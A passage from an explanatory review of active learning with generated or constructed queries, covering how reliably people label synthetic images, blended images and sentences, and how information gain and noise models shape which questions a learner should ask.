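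It is less clear whether the answers were consistent enough to be useful. In simulations, Huijser and van Gemert added random errors to a classifier's annotations. With errors of about three images, rows still improved the learner slightly more than single labeled images did. With errors of about four, this advantage disappeared on both digit tasks. People deviated by four images on the handwritten digits. On shoes and handbags they deviated by nine, well outside the simulated range.

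They also trained classifiers on a human annotator's answers to the first ten questions. The figures below are accuracies averaged over those ten questions. The oracle was either the human annotator or a classifier trained on all the labels.

| Task | Human, single images | Human, rows | Classifier, single images | Classifier, rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 8 | 85% | 88% | 89% | 91% |
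| House numbers | 57% | 58% | 63% | 64% |
| Shoe or handbag | 81% | 82% | 87% | 88% |

With a human oracle, rows improved accuracy by one to three points, and only the improvement on handwritten digits was statistically significant. Replacing the human with a classifier improved accuracy by three to six points. The choice of oracle therefore mattered more than the method being tested, so results that come only from simulated oracles warrant caution. Huijser and van Gemert's larger experiments, with 150 questions each, used only simulated oracles. They acknowledged that such simulations assume people will give the official label, which may be false close to the boundary.

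Rows work best for pictures, because people can take in a whole row at a glance. Huijser and van Gemert expected that finding the point of change in a series of documents or sound recordings would be tedious. They also noted that when two classes are far apart, many neighbouring images in the middle of the row look alike. They suggested asking people to mark both ends of this ambiguous stretch instead of a single point.

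### Generated behaviour and the weight on realism

Reddy and colleagues developed ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization") to find out what people value in the behaviour of an agent, such as a program that drives a car. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions. The learner trains a model to predict what will happen after each action, then uses it to compose imaginary trajectories. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the learner trains several neural networks to predict these labels and uses the networks as its hypotheses.

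ReQueST generates four kinds of query. The first maximizes the disagreement among the networks, and only this kind is strictly a disambiguation query. The second is a trajectory that the networks rate as highly as possible, to catch behaviour they wrongly rate highly. The third is one they rate as low as possible, to collect examples of danger. The fourth is as different as possible from everything the user has already labeled. For each kind, the learner adds λ times the log density of the trajectory, as in the robot's example.

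The best λ was different in each of three experiments. For handwritten digits, which Reddy and colleagues treated as single-step trajectories, an intermediate value worked best. In a car-racing game, the learner did best when it could only compose trajectories that were possible under its predictive model (λ = ∞). The third experiment, a navigation task on a square map with a trap in one corner, compared only λ = 0 and λ = ∞, and the agent needed λ = 0 to succeed. Reddy and colleagues had designed the task to produce this result, as a check. The agent started training in the corner opposite the trap and almost never went near the trap, but in the test it started close to it. With queries about imaginary trajectories, it learned to recognize every unsafe position without visiting one. Agents that used only queries about real trajectories from training never learned about the trap and failed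 in 75% of tests.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and a simulated user can label an unreadable picture as easily as a clear one. The intermediate λ still did best on digits, so realism must help in some way other than readability, probably by keeping queries close to the cases that matter later. The best λ would probably be higher if people were answering. Queries at λ = 0 could also become stranger than they did in these experiments, because the image tasks still searched a latent space rather than arbitrary pixels.

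A later study, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), used human contractors to apply ReQueST to an agent that collects apples in a simulated three-dimensional arena, seen from its own viewpoint. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the learner could build its predictive model. Other contractors then watched short generated clips and drew a curve for each showing how well the agent was doing from moment to moment, which took only ten hours in total.

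The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. The whole procedure, including the contractors' own falls while exploring, involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary trial-and-error training, in which an agent had to fall more than 900 times before it learned not to. People evidently understood the generated clips well enough to train a competent agent. Rahtz and colleagues considered clip quality essential for this. Their predictive model stayed coherent over long sequences and even showed a gate opening when the agent stepped on a button.

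This is good evidence that people can judge generated behaviour, but weaker evidence that they can answer disambiguation queries. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the other 200 showed what the learner rated as very good or very bad. None maximized disagreement. A clip of an agent about to walk off a cliff is also easy to judge. Only one contractor drew the curves in each round, so nobody knows whether a second person would have drawn similar ones.

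### Language models as generators

Language models have made it easy to generate text that reads naturally. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys active learning with such models and distinguishes methods that choose existing examples from methods that write new ones. In APE, a 2024 system, a committee of models looks for informative cases, the system writes new prompts, and human annotators label them. This is close to query by committee with constructed inputs.

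Other systems in the survey use a language model to write both the example and its label, and keep only the examples that meet a set standard of accuracy. Xia and colleagues describe human labels as the most accurate but often costly, and labels from language models as far cheaper. This price difference is a strong incentive to leave people out of the labeling.

Using a language model's answers in place of people's may be reasonable for many tasks. Most readers would agree on whether a review is favourable, for example, and a good model can usually predict what they would say. But a disambiguation query is supposed to find out what one particular person meant. A language model can predict what people generally do with newspapers, but not whether this owner is saving last week's for the crossword. If the model gives a plausible answer anyway, the robot will treat it as the owner's.

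Medical images are a harder case for generators. Angluin worried about simulated X-rays of tumours in 1988, and Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023) still warn, in *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis*, that the people who have to label generated images may be unable to identify them, although they consider recent generators very promising. Unreadable questions are also expensive in this field. Wang and colleagues put the median pay of an American radiologist at $219 an hour, and outlining the brain tumours in one patient's scans takes about an hour.

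### When two rules agree on every likely input

The main objection to all these methods is that keeping inputs realistic may rule out questions the learner needs. If two rules give the same answer for every likely input, only unlikely inputs can distinguish them, and a penalty on unlikely inputs steers the search away from those.

In the robot's example, the robot could ask a good question only because the ring was among the candidates. Without the ring, it has to choose between the smear, which the owner can't read, and the wrapper, which wouldn't help it tell its hypotheses apart. It asks about the smear if λ is below about 0.018 and about the wrapper if λ is higher. No value of λ produces a useful question, because neither candidate makes one.

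Reddy and colleagues give an example based on the trolley problem. A runaway train will hit the people on its current track unless the driver diverts it to another. One possible rule is to minimize the number of people harmed, and another is never to divert harm onto someone who would otherwise have been safe. In the ordinary situations they imagine for training, either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people than the other, so both rules lead to the same action. The rules conflict only if the current track has more people and the other has at least one, which almost never happens. Reddy and colleagues present this as the kind of query ReQueST should generate, but a large enough λ would prevent it from doing so.

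Keeping generated inputs realistic is easier to defend when mistakes do little harm and the future resembles the data. Rules that disagree on only one case in a million are then nearly equivalent in practice, because picking the wrong one causes at most one mistake in a million cases. But alignment researchers are interested in situations where one mistake could be a disaster, and the future may not resemble the data. In the navigation task, positions near the trap were very unlikely during training, but every test started there.

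Unlikely inputs can still be readable. People can easily understand a picture of a train with five people on one track and one on the other. It gets a low density only because p describes the situations that occurred in training, but the person answering just needs to recognize the scene. A designer can train the generator on a much broader collection of data than the examples for the task. An American tank in sunshine never occurs in the tank parable's training set, but it would be ordinary for a generator trained on millions of photographs of vehicles and landscapes.

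Reddy and colleagues did something similar in their digit experiment. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but they trained the generative model on all ten, so the learner could ask about a readable 3 that the training environment would never have produced. They did this to simplify the experiment, and it probably contributed a great deal to the result.

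Rahtz and colleagues ran a stricter test with the apple-collecting agent by building a version of its predictive model after removing every trajectory that contained a fall. The contractors judged new clips from this model, and the resulting agent was about as safe as the original. The remaining data still showed the agent approaching the edge, and people could mark clips of this as bad. This works when danger develops gradually. As a counterexample, Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there are almost no intermediate states between safe and broken. A generator trained only on successful grips cannot show near-accidents. They suggest that practice with plastic cups might help, if the model generalizes from plastic to porcelain.

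The objection therefore holds against a generator trained only on the task's own data, but is much weaker against one trained on far more data. It still applies fully when two rules differ only on inputs that no person could recognize. A broader generator doesn't help there, because any question that distinguishes the rules has to use one of those inputs.

### Realistic inputs without a settled answer

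Even a perfect generator solves only the first problem on the list, which is that people can't tell what they are looking at. It doesn't give them a view about it. The density p(x) describes how common an input is, while the probability of a label depends on how common the input is in one class compared with the other. If 5s and 7s are equally frequent, the probability that an image x is a 5 is

p(x | 5) / (p(x | 5) + p(x | 7)).

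Suppose a patch of static has a density of 10⁻⁶⁰ among both 5s and 7s, while a real but hurried scrawl has a density of 10⁻¹² among both. The realism term strongly favours the scrawl. But the formula gives a probability of one half for both images, so a person asked about the scrawl can see that it is a digit but has no more reason to call it a 5 than a 7.

Searching near the decision boundary, as Zhu and Bento do, means searching for such images. Huijser and van Gemert's rows must also contain some, unless the generator switches abruptly from one class to the other.

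Measuring disagreement between hypotheses, instead of the uncertainty of a single one, avoids part of this problem. ReQueST compares each network's prediction with the average of all of them. If two networks both give a scrawl a 50% chance of being a 5, each matches the average, so their disagreement is zero even though both predictions are as uncertain as possible. If one network gives a 100% chance of a 5 and the other a 100% chance of a 7, the disagreement is 1 bit, the maximum for two networks. The learner therefore favors cases where its hypotheses give confident but opposing predictions, such as the ring on the floor, over cases where all the predictions are uncertain.

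The hypotheses can also make confident, opposite predictions about something on which the person has no view. "Remove anything made of discarded material" clearly applies to the sculpture made of bottle tops and sweet wrappers, while "remove what nobody wants" clearly does not. A photorealistic picture of the sculpture would score well on both disagreement and realism but would not help the owner answer. Reddy and colleagues leave this judgement to the user, who can stop answering once the queries are genuinely ambiguous and not just difficult for the learner.

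## How people label images and sentences made to split models

Research on human vision provides better measurements of how people answer constructed queries than the original digit experiment did. Ordinary pictures are little help in finding out which neural networks recognize things the way people do, because good networks nearly always label them the same way. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore constructed images that two networks confidently assign to different classes, and asked people what was in them. Each network is a hypothesis about human recognition, so these images are disambiguation queries.

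The construction starts from random noise. To make an image that network A classifies as a 7 and network B as a 3, a program calculates the score

min{ A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7) },

where A(7) is the probability, according to A, that the image contains a 7. It then changes the pixels little by little to raise the score. If A gives 95% to a 7 and 2% to a 3, while B gives 90% to a 3 and 30% to a 7, the score is 0.7, and the program can improve it only by lowering B's probability for a 7. The researchers counted an image as controversial enough if it scored at least 0.75. The score has no term for realism, which corresponds to λ = 0 in ReQueST.

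In a test of nine networks, 30 people rated 720 constructed images and 100 real handwritten digits. For every image, they rated the presence of each of the ten digits on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. The ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so someone who saw no digit could give zero to all ten. Because this format has no chance level, Golan and colleagues calculated the correlation between each person's ratings and each network's outputs, where 1 would be a perfect match. A second experiment compared seven networks, and 60 people each rated 420 constructed images and 60 small photographs of animals and vehicles.

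When both networks were ordinary classifiers, trained only to assign labels, the constructed image was usually unrecognizable. When one of them also modelled what each digit looks like, the image was almost always a readable digit, and it matched that network's label. The search can probably get a label from an ordinary classifier by using details that mean nothing to people, but to get a 7 from a network that scores how well the image can be reconstructed as a 7, it has to produce something like a 7. A learner may therefore ask more readable questions if its hypotheses include a model of the inputs, even without a separate penalty on unrealistic inputs.

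The table shows average correlations with human ratings for four of the networks.

| Task | Network | Constructed images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary classifier (small VGG) | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Digits | Generative model of each digit (ABS) | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Animals and vehicles | Ordinary classifier (VGG-16) | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Animals and vehicles | Classifier that also models images (JEM-20) | 0.35 | 0.83 |

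The ordinary classifiers matched people better on real images, but the constructed images reversed the ranking. People also agreed with one another to some extent. The other participants' average ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any network did, although this includes agreement that an image contains nothing.

In pilot runs of the photograph experiment, a minority of participants gave zero to every class for every image that was not a real photograph. Golan and colleagues considered this overly conservative, so they told participants that every image contained hints of at least one class and that anything reminding them of a class should get at least 25%. They also offered a $5 bonus for detecting objects that were especially hard to recognize. This makes sense for comparing networks, since all-zero ratings do little to tell them apart. But the zeros matter to someone designing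 queries, because they show that some people found nothing to label in the constructed images. With the new instructions, a 25% rating for "cat" might mean only that part of the image looked vaguely like a cat.

### Choosing the less strange sentence

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, applied the same idea to nine language models, ranging from tables of word-pair frequencies to GPT-2. They showed 100 native English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which one they would be more likely to encounter in the world. Participants had to choose one, so chance is 50%, and rate their confidence on a three-point scale. Ten people judged each pair.

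With random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models mostly favoured the same sentence and predicted people's choices about equally well. Their accuracy differed more on real sentences selected because two models disagreed about them, and most on sentences constructed by a program, which replaced words until one model's probability for the sentence fell while the other's didn't. On these constructed pairs, GPT-2 predicted people's choices best, and the three weakest models matched them far less than half the time.

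In one constructed pair, all ten people chose "You can reach his stories on an instant" over "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope", though GPT-2 assigned the antelope sentence a higher probability. Unanimous answers like this are good evidence against a model, but they don't show that anyone finds the chosen sentence acceptable, since participants could not reject both. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that when two sentences are wrong in different ways, people have to weigh one fault against the other and may do so inconsistently.

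When people chose between a constructed sentence and the natural sentence it came from, they could reject the constructed one by choosing the original. They systematically did so, even when a model rated the constructed sentence at least as probable, and all nine models fell below chance at predicting these choices. Including an ordinary case among the options is therefore an easy way to find out whether people accept a constructed one or merely prefer it to something worse.

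### The dispute over adversarial images

An adversarial image is designed to make a network misclassify it. Some, called fooling images, are abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently classifies as a familiar object. The researchers who made a well-known set of fooling images described some as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested this claim.

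About 200 people took part in each experiment and were told that a machine had given surprising answers about some pictures. In the first experiment, participants saw 48 fooling images, each with the network's label and a label taken at random from another image, and guessed which label the machine had chosen. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and 98% of them did better than chance. When the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for an image it had classified as a bagel, 91% of participants did better than chance.

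In another experiment, participants could choose from all 48 labels for every image, and 88% of them beat chance. Zhou and Firestone then asked a new group "What is this?", so that participants were labeling the image instead of predicting a machine's answer, and 90% beat chance. The researchers concluded that human and machine classification of these images are robustly related.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected to how the percentages were calculated. With 48 labels and 48 images, a person guessing at random matches the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that measure, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing, because 26% would get two or more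 matches and 37% would get exactly one. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half the images.

Average agreement on individual images was 10% in both of those experiments. This is well above the 2% expected by chance, but people would also reach 10% if they narrowed the 48 labels to about ten and then guessed. Agreement varied widely between images. A few images clearly depicted their object, including one of a chain-link fence, but agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48.

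Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial features such as colour to eliminate labels. To test this, they took ten of the images and gave 200 people four labels for each, including the network's. For half the participants, the other three labels were drawn at random from the original set, and for the other half, they were chosen to share a visible feature with the image. One image contained a glowing orange curve, which the network classified as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. The second group's alternatives for it were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

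The table compares the two groups' results with those from Zhou and Firestone's experiments. All the images come from the same set of 48.

| Options shown with each image | Chance | Average agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label and one random label | 50% | 74% |
| Network's first and second choices | 50% | 62% |
| All 48 labels | 2% | 10% |
| Network's label and three random labels | 25% | 50% |
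| Network's label and three that share a visible feature | 25% | 28.5% |

Changing the three wrong labels removed nearly all the agreement, although the ten images and the correct answers stayed the same. An orange curve rules out a penguin or a keyboard, but not a lighter. People could eliminate about half the random alternatives but hardly any of the matched ones.

In this experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used their own judgement to choose matched labels that would make the task hard, so neither 28.5% nor 50% is the true rate of agreement. They later used 20 new images that at least nine out of ten networks had classified identically, and based the alternatives on labels that other people had suggested. Agreement was again well above chance with random alternatives, but slightly below chance with matched ones. The result with matched alternatives suggests that people did not recognize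 the networks' objects in these images.

Agreement also depended on the image. For ten of the categories, Dujmović and colleagues asked people which of five fooling images looked most like the object and which looked least like it. With random alternative labels, agreement was well above the 25% chance level for the best images and significantly below it for the worst. They also generated new images of static and had 200 people choose which of three matched a category. Agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above it for any single image. Zhou and Firestone had found 29% agreement on a different set of static images, where chance was 12.5%.

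The two groups therefore agree that people often do better than chance, but disagree about how much that means. Zhou and Firestone point out that the network, like the participants, is only picking the best label available. They doubt that their participants recognized most of the images. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but a classifier has no way to express that difference. This is a fair defence of the comparison with machines, but it also means that the participants' choices recorded what the images resembled rather than what the participants thought they were.

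People may not be aware of what they are responding to. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that small changes to natural images, which an observer might dismiss as imaging artifacts, affect human perception as well as machine perception.

### Labels for blended images

In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) showed people images much like the midpoints in Baum's algorithm. They made the images with mixup, a training method that blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. A blend of 75% dog image and 25% aeroplane image, for example, gets the label "75% dog, 25% aeroplane". The experiment tested whether people see the same proportions.

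Researchers showed 81 people a total of 2,070 blends of small photographs, told them which two classes each blend contained, and asked what proportions other participants would say it was made from. People gave their answers and their confidence on sliders. As the true proportions changed, the typical answers followed a rough S-curve instead of a straight line. This fits earlier research on categorical perception, in which people's judgements change slowly within a category and quickly near its boundary. The median answer for even blends was about 50%, but answers for some images were far from it. People judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one of a car and a bird to be 87% car.

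Average confidence fell from 0.79 for 90/10 blends to 0.63 for even blends. Yet people gave nearly the same answer when the same image reappeared later in the session, with a median change of 3 percentage points. People can evidently judge pixel averages consistently, at least over a few minutes and when they know what is in the image.

A much smaller follow-up did not tell people which classes were in the blends. Eight participants labelled 100 images between them, with two people seeing each image. They named the most likely class and gave it a percentage, could add a second class, and listed any classes that were definitely absent. On average, 38.3% of the probability in the resulting labels fell on classes that were not in the blend. This probably overstates what people thought they saw, because Collins and colleagues spread some of the probability over every class that a participant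 had not ruled out. Still, people seem to have seen other classes in these images. They could not report this in the main experiment because it told them the two classes, much as a short list of labels limits what people can report about fooling images.

Collins and colleagues also trained classifiers on the blends to see whether human labels were more useful than the ones mixup computes. They measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a classifier's predictions are closer to the range of labels people give to real photographs. Cross-entropy was 1.65 with the computed labels and rose to 1.78 with the average proportions people gave. It fell to 1.48 when Collins and colleagues also used people's confidence ratings, spreading a label over more classes if people had been unsure of it.

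### From a forced choice to a rule

Disambiguation queries are especially prone to this problem because the learner's hypotheses supply the options. If one rule predicts "5" and the other predicts "7", the obvious question is "5 or 7?", and someone who sees only a blur with a flat top can still answer it. Agreement above chance shows that something in the image affected the choice, but not whether the person would give such an image that label under their own rule, which is the information the learner needs.

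Suppose a learner is choosing between two rules for "volcano": a mountain that erupts, or anything with a glowing orange curve. It shows someone the fooling image and offers the labels "volcano" and "keyboard". The person chooses "volcano" because the image looks slightly more like one. The learner then rejects the mountain rule, which the person meant, and keeps the orange-curve rule, which the person would have dismissed at once if the learner had stated it.

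Asking more people doesn't help. If 60% of them lean towards "volcano" because of the colour, a majority of 100 people will choose it about 97% of the time. That would show almost certainly which label the image resembles more, but would give no evidence that anyone would call it a volcano. Adding "lighter" to the options, showing a photograph of a real volcano alongside, or letting people answer "neither" or "I don't know" could provide some.

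## Choosing questions by how reliably people answer them

The earlier formula for the information gain of a yes-or-no question assumes that the person always answers correctly. When people make mistakes, a question that splits the hypotheses evenly can be nearly worthless. A more general formula allows for this:

I(answer; hypothesis) = H(answer) − Σ p(h) H(answer | h).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. In the second term, H(answer | h) is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew h was the intended rule, and the sum averages this over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities p(h). This term penalizes the question for the person's own uncertainty. If people never made mistakes, it would be zero and the formula would reduce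 to the earlier one.

Suppose the robot can ask one of two questions. Question A shows a badly lit photograph of a wrapper on the table. Half of the hypotheses predict "remove" and half predict "leave", but the owner answers such questions correctly only 60% of the time. Question B shows a clear photograph of a ring on the floor. The hypotheses split 80/20 in favour of "leave", and the owner answers such questions correctly 95% of the time.

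For question A, the robot assigns each answer a probability of 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. Whichever rule is right, the answers are split 60/40, so the second term is 0.97 bits and the gain is about 0.03 bits. For question B, the robot assigns "leave" a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. The first term is 0.78 bits, the second is 0.29 bits, and the gain is about 0.49 bits, roughly 17 times the gain from question A. If the owner never made mistakes, A would be the better question, with a gain of 1 bit against 0.72 for B. The owner would have to answer A correctly about 89% of the time for it to match B.

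### Volume removal and options that look the same

Robotics researchers ran into this problem when they asked people to compare behaviours. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) constructed pairs of trajectories for a self-driving car and asked people which they preferred. The answers were used to learn a reward function, a formula that scores how good a behaviour is. The learner chose the pair whose answer was expected to remove the most volume from the space of possible reward functions, and it converged faster than learners that did not choose or construct their questions.

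Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this criterion. For a pair of options, the volume-removal score is 1 − P₁² − P₂², where P₁ and P₂ are the learner's overall probabilities that the person will choose each one. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two probabilities are equal. This happens when the hypotheses disagree evenly, but also when the person is going to guess. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical options always gets the maximum score.

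| Question | Learner's uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Person's own uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: badly lit wrapper | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| B: clear ring | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Two identical options | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

Volume removal had worked well in practice only because the search for a pair of options usually stopped at another good candidate before it reached a pair whose options were identical. Even then, the two options could be very hard to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range in half, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

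The robot could split the range at the same point by offering 2.5 and 7.5 instead. Bıyık and colleagues use a standard model of human choice in which a person picks the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference in reward. Suppose reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the preferred speed. Someone who prefers 2 metres per second picks the better option 55% of the time when offered 4.9 and 5.1, and 99% of the time when offered 2.5 and 7.5. Averaged over all possible preferences, the first pair yields 0.007 bits of information and the second about 0.74. The wider pair is still hard to choose between for the few people who prefer a speed close to 5.

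In simulations, where the correct answers are known, simulated users made five or six mistakes per run with volume removal and about three with information gain. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods on people, with 15 participants for two simulated tasks (driving a car and tossing an object into a basket) and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and preferred the behaviour the robot had learned by information gain.

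The preference for the final behaviour is the most useful of these results, because people can find a question easy and still answer it wrongly. Nobody could count the participants' mistakes, since only the participants knew what they wanted.

### Effort and time

Answering a question also takes time and effort. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for this from each question's information gain, and prove that the learner should stop asking once every question's score is negative. With a penalty of 0.05 bits per question, the robot should still ask its owner question B but not question A. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) accounts for the risk that people will skip a burdensome question by weighting its information gain by the probability that they will respond.

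Another way to account for effort is to maximize bits per second. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed people on three kinds of question about whether words have positive or negative connotations. They then simulated how many answers a learner would need to reach 75% accuracy, drawing the answers from human ratings of each word. The last column multiplies the time per answer by the number of answers needed.

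| Question | Time per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking needs the fewest answers, but picking one word takes slightly less time overall. The learner in this experiment chose words with the same kind of formula as above, so it avoided neutral words such as "table". People's labels for "table" are unpredictable because the word has no clear connotation, and collecting more labels would not make them more predictable.

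A clearer explanation can also make a question easier to answer. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied a robot arm that learns to carry a mug of coffee from human demonstrations. People who demonstrate a task usually attend to some aspects and neglect others, for example by keeping the mug away from a laptop but not from a person sitting nearby. Their method discards what the robot has inferred about the neglected aspects, so that when the robot uses information gain to select pairs of trajectories, it picks pairs that differ in those aspects. The robot can also tell the person what it is uncertain about and ask them to focus on that.

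Twelve participants tried the task with and without each of two changes: better-targeted questions and explanations. After ten questions, each change had significantly improved how well the learned behaviour met the goals, and using both worked better than using either alone. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload that participants reported. Better-targeted questions had no measurable effect on workload, so a question that is more informative for the learner is not necessarily easier for the person.

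Merker and colleagues told participants the goals, including keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop. The study therefore measured how well people can apply a rule they were given, which is easier than working out what they want themselves. The explanation also changes what an answer means, because the learner assumes that the person ignores every aspect except the one the explanation named. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give that aspect, and another preferred to balance all of them. If participants did balance the aspects, the learner misinterpreted some of their answers. In simulations with one neglected aspect, where the simulated users did ignore the others, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that aspect against the others.

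### Errors that repetition can and cannot correct

The figure of 60% for question A doesn't specify why the owner is wrong 40% of the time, and the remedy depends on the cause. If each mistake is independent of the others, like a slip of the finger, the robot can repeat the question and take the majority answer. By the normal approximation, a majority of n answers is right 95% of the time when

(r − ½)√n / √(r(1 − r)) = 1.645,

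where r is the probability that a single answer is right. At r = 0.6, this takes about 65 repetitions. At 70% it takes about 15, and at 55% about 270.

Taking the majority also wastes information, since a vote of 33 to 32 counts the same as one of 60 to 5. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) presents a method that uses every answer. The learner constructs inputs to locate a flat boundary, as Baum's did, but the oracle gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability ρ. The learner assigns a probability to every possible direction of the boundary and asks a question that splits the total probability in half. It then multiplies the probability of each direction by 2(1 − ρ) if that direction agrees with the answer, and by 2ρ if it doesn't.

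With 60% accuracy, these factors are 1.2 and 0.8. A wrong answer lowers the probability of the intended rule by a fifth instead of eliminating the rule, and later answers can raise the probability again.

In two dimensions, the number of questions grows in proportion to log(1/ε) + log(1/δ), where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. An ordinary bisection that repeats each question until the majority answer is reliable needs a number proportional to log(1/ε) × (log log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)), because it has to get every step right. For ε = δ = 1/1,000, the two expressions come to about 14 and 61, before constant factors. For inputs of d numbers, Chen and colleagues combine d − 1 two-dimensional searches, so the total grows only in proportion to d. They designed the method for automated science and for reverse engineering classifiers, where an instrument or a program answers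 the questions and it is more plausible to assume independent errors than with people.

If the robot shows the owner the same dark photograph 65 times, it will probably get the same answer every time, because people remember what they said. Angluin and colleagues write that when errors are persistent, a learner has to use groups of related queries whose answers can correct one another. Suppose the owner misjudges one picture in ten and never changes their mind about any of them. Asking three times about the same picture gives the robot a 90% chance of being right. If it instead asks about three different pictures that the intended rule must treat alike, such as wrappers on three different tables, the majority answer is right 97% of the time.

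This requires the learner to identify in advance the cases that the rule treats alike, which may be what it is trying to learn. The mistakes must also have separate causes. The owner who doesn't know that the robot crushes what it removes will approve the removal of every battery, no matter how many the robot asks about.

Angluin and colleagues also studied a harsher model, in which an adversary chooses which membership queries get persistent wrong answers. They showed that a learner can still identify several families of rules exactly if the number and length of the affected inputs are limited and all equivalence queries are answered correctly. Angluin had doubted that human experts could reliably answer equivalence queries. They also considered persistent answers of "I don't know", which are easier to handle than persistent mistakes because the learner can see which answers are missing.

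### Noise that grows near the boundary

Chen and colleagues assume that errors are equally likely everywhere. If so, a person would mislabel a perfect 5 as often as a hybrid of a 5 and a 7, but people did not behave this way in the digit experiment. In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak analysed the case where errors become more likely near the decision boundary.

Their simplest case is a single limit, like the age at which the owner wants a newspaper removed. Let η(x) be the probability that the owner says "remove" about a newspaper of age x, and let θ be the age at which it passes one half. Near the limit, the owner's reliability follows

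|η(x) − ½| ≈ c|x − θ|^(κ−1),

where c is a constant and κ (kappa) describes the noise. If κ = 1, the probability jumps at the limit, for example from 40% to 60%. If κ = 2, it rises steadily through one half, so questions very close to the limit get answers that are almost coin flips. With a larger κ, the curve flattens out around the limit and a wider range of questions is nearly useless. Castro and Nowak consider κ = 2 the most likely case in practice, because small errors in measuring x are enough to smooth out a jump.

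The table shows how fast the excess error falls as the number of labels, n, grows. Excess error is the error beyond that of the best possible rule, which also sometimes disagrees with an inconsistent person. The last two columns show how many times as many labels a learner needs to cut its excess error by a factor of 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Noise | Error with chosen questions | Error with random cases | Extra labels, chosen questions | Extra labels, random cases |
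|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 (jump) | exponential in n | n^−1 | a fixed number more | 100 times |
| κ = 2 (steady rise) | n^−1 | n^−2/3 | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| κ = 3 (flatter) | n^−3/4 | n^−3/5 | 460 times | 2,150 times |
| κ → ∞ (flat) | n^−1/2 | n^−1/2 | 10,000 times | 10,000 times |

A rough argument gives the rates for κ = 2. At a distance t from the limit, the owner's answers are better than chance by an amount proportional to t, so the learner needs about 1/t² answers there to tell which side of the limit it is on. With n chosen questions, it can therefore locate the limit to within about 1/√n. The excess error is proportional to t², and so to 1/n, because the misjudged range has width t and the owner's preference within it is only about t away from even. With random cases, only a fraction t of the n labels falls that close to the limit, so n × t has to reach 1/t². The learner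 then locates the limit only to within about n^(−1/3), and its excess error is about n^(−2/3).

Choosing questions still helps when κ = 2, but it no longer gives the exponential advantage that motivated bisection. The advantage also shrinks when each input consists of many measurements. If the boundary is in ten dimensions and the learner can assume only minimal smoothness, the error falls very slowly and at almost the same rate with chosen questions (n^(−2/11)) as with random cases (n^(−1/6)).

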